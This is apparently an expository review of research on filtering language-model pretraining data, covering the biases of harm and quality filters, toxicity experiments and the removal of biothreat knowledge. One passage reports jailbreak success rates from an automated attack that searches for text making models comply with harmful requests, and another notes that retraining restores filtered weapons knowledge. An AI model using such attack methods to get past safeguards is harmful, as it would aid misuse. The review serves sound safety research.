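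Their other comparisons show that different harm filters flag different text. The sexual-word list mostly matched words such as "sex" and "nude", while the slur list matched words such as "slave" and "blacks", which are common in history and news. Two toxicity classifiers, Profanity-check and the Dolma corpus's classifier, each flagged over 2,000 sentences, but Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore largely determines which harms are removed.

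Both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences flagged by a harm filter than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia-style filter kept over 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the WebText-style filter kept 69% and 55%. A developer who relied on either quality filter for safety would therefore have made the corpus slightly more toxic on average.

### Filters, guardrails and two human readers

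A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen the prompts and answers of a deployed system. The filters were the same two word lists, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

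The sexual-word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. Llama-Guard, for instance, flagged 38.1% of them and 21.5% of cisgender mentions. Among the other filters, the slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, Dolma's classifier flagged the two at similar rates, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The figures were most extreme for mentions of Central Americans. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%, and the slur list and HateBERT each flagged under 1%.

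Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that filters remove three-quarters of all text about transgender people. Suppose that two groups each appear in 1,000 sentences. Filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, including 8 that the word list flags for sexual words, and 100 about the second, including 50 that the word list flags. As a share of flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it removes about six times as much text about the second. The rates are therefore better evidence of why filters flag text about a group than of how much of it they remove.

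If every sentence triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so the published account of the calculation must be wrong or incomplete. The Central American result also needs checking, because a batch of near-identical sex adverts could push a rate close to 100% as easily as ordinary pages about Honduras could. Counting the distinct websites those sentences came from would help to show which explanation is right.

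To look for harms that the filters had missed, the same researchers ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or roughly 1.5–4%. Over two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to catch. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. Most of MD-Judge's flags, 2,948 sentences, were for toxicity and offensive portrayals of groups, which three of the filters do target.

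However, a sentence that a guardrail flags isn't necessarily harmful. Two people read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. If the 91.3% figure held for the sentences that only guardrails flagged, most of the "missed" harms would be false alarms.

In 76 cases, the readers wanted to keep practical information, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. In 54 cases, they wanted to keep a political viewpoint. One example was an accusation that the Democratic Party used asylum to bring in voters. All three guardrails flagged it as unsafe, but none of the filters did. A developer who used these guardrails to clean a corpus would therefore risk unintentionally filtering by viewpoint.

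The 88.5% figure is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. Both readers were undergraduate linguistics students on an internship. They agreed on 85% of their judgements, but after correction for chance their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also chose many of the sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them. The sample therefore contains more hard cases than a filter normally processes, so it can't give the error rate for flagged text in general. A random sample of deleted pages, judged by more readers from more backgrounds, would give a much better estimate.

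### Whose writing counts as high quality

Quality filters delete much more text than content filters do, so their side effects could easily be larger. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The score is the filter's estimated probability that a text is high quality. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

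Each effect was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher when the local median home value doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points. All the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject made a much larger difference. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used the first or second person scored about five points lower.

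The filter's scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

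Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of audit to the wider web in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, and then tested ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. They compared classifiers mostly by which pages would be removed if a developer deleted the tenth that each classifier scored lowest. Under that rule, a copy of GPT-3's filter would delete 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages. Journalists' and game developers' pages were less likely to be deleted. The researchers conclude that some quality classifiers act like topic filters.

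Region mattered most for the language filters. CLD2, a widely used language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a cluster about equipment, which scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still got the lowest scores from all four language detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detectors failed to recognize English text that was full of product and place names.

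Several results suggest that filters do not simply favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. They had expected polished corporate writing to survive filtering more often than personal pages, but the simple quality rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher deleted 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Quality classifiers did give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was small. The researchers tested each filter alone, but developers apply several in a row, which could compound these gaps or cancel them.

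### Topic shares before and after

The clearest measurements of how filtering changes the mix of topics come from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They trained a classifier to sort pages into 24 topics and applied it to a 200-billion-token corpus before and after two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu selects pages with educational value, and DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The table shows some topics' shares of the text.

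| Topic | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Adult content | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext each kept about 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens. Combined with the subject shares, this implies that FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 56% of the science text, 32% of the health text and 3% of the entertainment text. No blocklist in these audits deletes anywhere near 97% of a subject this broad and harmless. DCLM-fasttext raised the shares of entertainment and games, and even of adult content, which FineWeb-Edu removed almost entirely. Switching from one quality filter to the other would change the corpus's subject matter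 more than most content filters do.

The same definition of quality can favour different topics in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, adapted FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value to Romanian and had a language model label the pages used to train their filter. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered English and Romanian text, but filtering shrank that share in English and increased it in Romanian. The filtered Romanian corpus also had much less science than the English one. The cause could be the labels, the classifier or the pages, but a developer can't assume that a filter audited in one language will behave the same way in another.

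### Deleted text and trained models

All of these audits measure data, so they don't directly test the critics' claims about models. Dodge and colleagues write that such deletions will directly cause models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities. That may be true, but they did not compare a model trained with the blocklist to one trained without it. Removal is also not always a loss for the people concerned, since some authors would rather keep their writing out of training data, as Lucy and colleagues point out.

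A corpus can also change drastically while a model's test scores improve. Wettig and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on equal amounts of text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection averaged 54.2% on nine standard tests, compared with 51.6% for the one trained without that filter. Those tests mostly cover academic subjects and common sense, so a model could miss most of what it would have learned about films and soap operas without scoring lower.

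## Experiments that vary the amount of toxic text

Researchers test the effect of filtering by training one model on a full corpus and another on a filtered version, then giving both the same tests. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Many vary the amount of toxic text because it is easy to measure. The Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a passage from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. It was trained on online comments that people had labelled for insults, threats and profanity.

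### Toxicity filters against quality filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. To test toxicity filters, they took C4 without its blocklist and deleted every document that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. To test quality filters, they used the classifier behind Google's PaLM model, which scores pages by how much they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also ran each filter in reverse, deleting the least toxic pages or those with the best quality scores. They fine-tuned the models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on 27. The table shows how test scores changed relative to a model trained on all of C4.

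| Filter | Data kept | Average change | Change on book questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.6% |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | +0.1% |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −1.4% |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% | +3.8% |
| Quality, threshold 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | −4.0% |
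| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% | +2.1% |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models slightly worse at answering questions that have little to do with abuse. Quality filters improved average performance at every threshold, even when they deleted more than half of the text.

Longpre and colleagues caution that toxicity filtering may have hurt performance only because it left less data. Their settings imply that every model trained on about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models probably trained on the same amount of text, but with some of it repeated. Comparing filters in the table gives a rough control for this loss of variety. A quality filter that kept 73% of the text raised the average by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%. Deleting the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%. Each figure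 comes from a single training run, but the amount of data alone can't easily explain this pattern.

The filtered models may have done worse because they lost long, well-edited prose rather than because they lost abuse. C4's high-toxicity pages are about two and a half times as long as its average page, and they get better quality scores than its low-toxicity pages. In the Pile, an open collection of 22 sources, books have by far the most profanity and sexual content. A toxicity filter therefore deletes a lot of well-edited prose. A cleaner test would delete the same amount of harmless text of similar length and quality, but the researchers didn't run one.

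The results for book questions are odd, because the quality filter favours text that resembles books. They come from a single dataset, NarrativeQA. Longpre and colleagues (2024) left NarrativeQA out of the averages in the conference version of the paper, which changed the averages by at most 0.2 points.

### Producing abuse and recognising it

Toxicity filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text. Longpre and colleagues had each model continue each prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The strictest filter on C4 reduced that share from 84.6% to 55.0% for toxic prompts and from 41.8% to 19.8% for harmless ones.

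The same filter also made the model worse at recognising abuse. The researchers measured recognition as the percentage of times a model ranks a random toxic passage above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. It fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest test, a round of DynaHate made up of examples people wrote to fool a classifier.

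The DynaHate result weakens the argument that developers can use labelled examples to teach a model to recognise toxic text later. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each test's training examples, and the model pretrained on heavily filtered data still did worse.

The effect of milder filters on recognition is harder to judge because the paper gives two sets of recognition scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and they differ by as much as 1.9 points on one test. Deleting 14% of C4 reduced toxic output by 24% and lowered average recognition by 1.6%, which is close to that difference. However, recognition fell a little further each time the researchers tightened the filter, and chance is unlikely to produce that steady decline on both C4 and the Pile.

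C4's original blocklist gave a worse tradeoff than the classifier. The blocklist deleted 21% of the data, and the classifier deleted 24% at a threshold of 0.5. Both lowered recognition by 1.8%, but the blocklist reduced toxic output by only 26%, compared with 35% for the classifier.

Quality filters tended to have the opposite effect. Recognition improved by up to 1.8%, and toxic output rose by 7–11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that two quality filters kept a larger share of flagged sentences than of sentences overall. If a developer uses a quality filter and a toxicity filter together, each may partly cancel the other's effect on toxic output.

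### Deleting whole sources

Some filters drop entire websites. Longpre and colleagues tested a more extreme version by training models on the Pile with a different kind of source removed each time. The table shows seven of the nine results, again as changes relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

| Source deleted | Share of data | Question answering | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
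|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | −1.2% | 0.0% |

Removing books, which make up 7% of the data, hurt performance far more than removing code and mathematics, which make up 19%. This is partly because the tests don't require programming. Still, the sources whose removal hurt performance most were broad ones, and removing them also reduced toxic output the most. A developer who judged sources by their toxicity might therefore drop some of the most useful ones.

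The effect of removing a source also depended on whether the model could learn the same things elsewhere. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% without the academic papers but fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl, presumably because web pages cover most of the material in school exams. But removing the biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, so the rest of the Pile evidently didn't make up for the loss. These results support the defenders' argument that other pages cover the same facts, but only for subjects covered in many kinds of source.

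Another of their experiments suggests that later training doesn't fully repair gaps in pretraining data. The researchers trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and fine-tuned them on dated examples of tasks such as classifying news articles. Performance fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test.

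### Text by and about minorities

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether filtering makes models worse at handling text from and about minorities, as Dodge and colleagues had predicted. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively.

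They compared the models mainly by their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. The strictest filter raised the loss on C4 to roughly that of a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Mild filtering raised the model's loss only slightly overall but made it much worse at predicting toxic text. Deleting 15% of documents raised the loss on C4's least toxic pages from 2.30 to 2.33. On the most toxic pages, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.16, which was worse than the much smaller unfiltered model's 2.91.

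Filtering raised the loss for every group that Welbl and colleagues examined, but not equally:

- Gender: the unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, it did worse on the actresses.
- Ethnicity: text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but it suffered the largest increase.
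- Dialect: tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

The results for gender and ethnicity are especially good evidence against the filter, because it created a disadvantage that the unfiltered model didn't have. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found similar damage from other methods of making models less toxic, such as fine-tuning on harmless text. It attributes the damage to toxicity classifiers that treat African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic because they were trained on biased data. A better classifier might avoid much of this harm.

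A small difference in loss also doesn't show that a filter treats groups fairly. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's outputs can raise the loss per token by at most −ln ε ÷ n, where n is the number of tokens in the document. If the filter accepts a quarter of all outputs and a document has 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.014, even if the filter rejects every output about women.

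The study also compared Perspective's scores with the judgments of 49 human raters. On average, the raters also judged filtered models to be less toxic. But after strong filtering, most of the passages that Perspective still rated as highly toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated that model's continuations of African American English tweets as toxic more often than its continuations of White-aligned tweets, but the human raters found no such gap. A developer who kept tightening the filter to improve the score could remove harmless mentions of gay people without making the model any less abusive.

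In this study, filtering the model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering its pretraining data. Without either filter, 87% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Training on the least toxic 22% of documents reduced that to 41%. Generating up to four continuations each time and keeping one that a second classifier accepted reduced it to 31%, with no change to the training data. Combining the two methods reduced it to 8%, so filtering the pretraining data still helped.

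### Superposition and entanglement

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a base model's toxicity matters less than how much remains afterwards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard, examines whether toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later, starting from how models store concepts.

A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a feature of the text, such as being insulting, often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this overlap superposition. If the direction for insults overlaps with the one for medical slang, pushing the model away from insults also pushes it away from medical slang.

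Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. For example, three features in a plane can spread out evenly, with 60 degrees between their lines, and each then has an entanglement of 0.5. Alternatively, two features can share a line, each with an entanglement of 1, while the third is at right angles to them and has an entanglement of 0. With N features in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1)M)), so the features can't all have an entanglement of 0.

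To see which features become most entangled, the researchers trained a tiny model with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial processes, which each cycle through the same four symbols in a different way. This gave 12 features in four dimensions, so the largest entanglement had to be at least 0.43. The researchers then made one process rarer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. The rare process's features were more entangled than the rest. As that process's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

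A toy model with 12 features is much simpler than a model of English, but there is separate evidence that frequency matters in real language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. In OLMo-7B, a consistent direction for a relation formed once its subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in the pretraining data. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

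There is also evidence that well-separated concepts are easier to control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, on 36 datasets of contrasting behaviours. Steering worked better when the activations for the two behaviours formed clearly separate clusters.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

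For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts come from its /pol/ board, which *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. Every model received the same amount of clean text from C4, so the models with more 4chan data trained on more text in total.

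The added posts had little effect on general ability. With the total number of tokens held equal, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would score 25%. The average on eight other tests stayed at 51–52%.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none. The gain was larger for the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which are the only heads that steering uses.

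Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity as the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They used Perspective to score the models' continuations of 3,000 Toxigen prompts from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the model trained on 10% 4chan, and gives their losses on ordinary web text as a check on fluency.

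| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

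The 4chan model was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The same was true on a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, although the advantage under weak steering was smaller (20.1 compared with 24.8).

The benefit varied by treatment, from 20 points for weak steering and 11 for preference training to under two for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were general instructions that did not specifically teach politeness, which may be why fine-tuning did little for either model. A developer who relied mostly on this kind of fine-tuning would have little reason to add toxic text.

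Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity score but made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it gave the actual next token fell, on a geometric average, to 54% of what it had been. Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer, and the 4chan model was still less toxic. It scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

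Adding more toxic text didn't always lower the model's toxicity. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, toxicity was lowest with 15% 4chan data (26.9) and rose to 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues have no established explanation for the reversal, and they advise developers to find the best amount by experiment.

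They also attacked the models with a program that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This last difference is 15 prompts, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 10% of the time.

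### From 4chan to an ordinary crawl

The web crawls that developers filter may contain less toxic text than a training mix with 10% 4chan. Welbl and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4. The smallest share of 4chan that Li and colleagues tested, 5%, is close to the higher figure. At that share, toxicity after preference training was 33.9 on Toxigen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, and 19.9 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 28–30. The benefit might therefore appear at realistic levels, although a few per cent of mildly toxic web pages may not teach a model what a few per cent of /pol/ does.

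The experiment also can't show that toxicity was what helped, because 4chan differs from C4 in other ways. Its posts are short and conversational, and people argue in them. Toxigen's prompts are about minorities, a constant subject on /pol/. Training a third set of models on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum discussion would help separate these explanations.

Scale could matter even more. If a model needs a certain *number* of toxic examples, rather than a certain share, to form a clear concept of toxicity, a large corpus may supply enough of them even after filtering. The 0.6% of C4's 365 million pages that are toxic come to about two million, and the largest developers now train on far more text than C4 contains. The results for OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B suggest that larger models also need fewer examples. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found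 that models become steerable at different points in training for different concepts, so a small model trained on 20 billion tokens may be a poor guide to a large one trained on trillions.

An older result from Welbl and colleagues seems to contradict the claim that filtered models end up more toxic after steering. Steering reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 76% for their unfiltered model, and from 41% to 37% for their most heavily filtered one. The unfiltered model improved more but remained much more toxic. The two studies differ in steering method, in how much toxic text the unfiltered model was trained on and in how much clean text the filter removed, so they don't settle which result is typical.

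Li and colleagues measured toxicity only with Perspective, not with human raters. A difference as large as the one between 36.3 and 16.3 is probably real, because Welbl and colleagues found that human ratings broadly followed Perspective's averages. Very low scores are harder to interpret, since strong steering damages fluency and garbled text may score as harmless simply because it is meaningless. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw can change the classifier without notice, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

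### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 4chan experiment, successful or failed. The closest later work tests parts of the idea.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) supports the general claim that pretraining text affects how a model responds to post-training. It compared models trained on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining, followed by identical fine-tuning and preference training. The models trained on safety text lost less of their safety. On a set of unsafe requests called XSTest, the measure of lost safety was 35.7 for these models and 51.2 for those trained on web text. But a corpus about safety is very different from a corpus of abuse, so this result provides little evidence about whether toxic text itself helps.

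Evidence from image generators is less favorable to adding harmful data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on a larger share of unsafe images produced more unsafe images. Filtering barely reduced image quality, contrary to what critics of filtering would expect. However, fine-tuning on only safe images made every model less safe, including those trained on filtered data. The paper therefore recommends treating a filtered model's safety as a starting point, since later training can reduce it.

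*Deep Ignorance* cites Li and colleagues and a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that filtering out toxic text can leave safety-tuned models more vulnerable to some attacks. Li and colleagues' evidence for this is the attack on 200 prompts, a test too small to support much. Safety Pretraining, a separate project, similarly concluded that censoring the data isn't the way to make a model safe, though *Deep Ignorance* doubts that this applies to dangerous scientific knowledge.

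## Experiments that remove a field of knowledge

People can be abusive about any subject, so a toxicity filter deletes text throughout a corpus. A filter for dangerous science has a narrower target, and researchers can test a model trained on the filtered data on neighbouring subjects to see how much else it lost. Most of these experiments remove part of biology or medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, which lets the researchers publish more of their data and results.

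### A blocklist of biological terms

*Deep Ignorance* compares 6.9-billion-parameter models that researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained from scratch. The researchers wanted to remove background knowledge that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for it. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Half of the midtraining text was web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and example instructions.

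The filter had one or two stages. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178, which a language model had picked out of relevant research papers. In the one-stage version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. In the two-stage version, a small classifier scored the flagged documents, and the researchers deleted only those above a threshold. For the filtered models, they used a little of the remaining text twice so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

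Most of what the blocklist deleted was probably harmless. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so a page for kidney transplant patients could easily match twice. Among labelled test documents, 44–58% of those flagged were real targets, but the share on the web was probably much lower. When the researchers deleted only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, they removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. By that measure, about one in nine of the blocklist's deletions was on target.

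The table shows the results for each combination of filters. Guessing would score 25% on the biothreat questions. The general tests are MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biothreat, options shown | Biothreat, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
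| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the researchers hid the options and compared how probable the model found each answer on its own, every filter brought accuracy down to about chance. Scores stayed higher with the options shown, perhaps because a model can guess from their wording. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set. The researchers had dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. They also tested whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap remained.

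The general scores held up much better. The paper reports no apparent net loss of ability outside biology. In a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, the team wrote that it was surprised by how little the models lost, and that it now considers underfiltering a more common concern than overfiltering.

The higher averages under some filters are not good evidence that filtering helps. They come almost entirely from LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, where scores ranged from 47% to 54%. Scores on that test seem unstable, because the same unfiltered model scores 47.1% in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another.

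MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points in both models whose midtraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone. They fell by only 0.1 and 1.0 points in the two models where the classifier was also applied to the midtraining documents and restored harmless science. Midtraining made up only 9% of the tokens, so keeping harmless science at that stage may protect general knowledge more than keeping it earlier in training. However, each figure comes from a single model.

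### Biology and medicine near the target

The paper charts high-school and college biology separately from other subjects and describes the filters' effects on general ability, including biology, as minor. But a minor loss in biology can't explain the 1.7-point fall in MMLU. The researchers counted four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology, and if every subject counts equally, those four would have to fall by an average of 24 points to lower the total by 1.7. Unless the fall is due to chance, some of it probably came from the other 53 subjects. These include anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical courses, which all use many terms like those on the blocklist. A separate score for medicine would show whether the loss occurred there.

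The filtered models could still use the deleted facts when a prompt supplied them. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

The filter therefore removed facts, but the model could still read about them. This supports the argument that a clinic could restore deleted harmless knowledge through the prompt. The researchers suggest that developers of closed models could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

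Filtered models also need much more retraining to regain the removed knowledge than models whose developers tried to suppress it after pretraining. Enough retraining still restores it.

### What Anthropic's thresholds cost

Chen and colleagues looked for similar damage from Anthropic's weapons filter by training models on data filtered at several thresholds. They reported a 33% reduction in the above-chance score on harmful questions, but the absolute drop was small. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing.

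At the threshold that produced this result, they found no significant loss of harmless abilities. At the other thresholds they plotted, four of the five harmless abilities they tested also held up, including chemistry and biology, which an overly aggressive filter would be most likely to damage. Mathematics got worse at some thresholds and better at others, which is probably noise.

The experiment also showed that it is hard to choose a filter without training a model on the filtered data. On labelled test documents, the expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had an F1 score (which combines missed targets and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) of 0.96, and the smaller one that Anthropic used instead had 0.94. But when the researchers added a prompted classifier as a second check, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ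 too much from the test documents, which Claude had written.

The same problem could hide side effects. The harmless test documents were Claude's answers to MMLU questions in chemistry and biology, and the researchers then used MMLU questions in the same subjects to check for unintended loss of knowledge. A filter that keeps textbook answers may still wrongly remove a farmer's notes on pesticides or a forum post about an accidental poisoning.

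### Deleting words instead of pages

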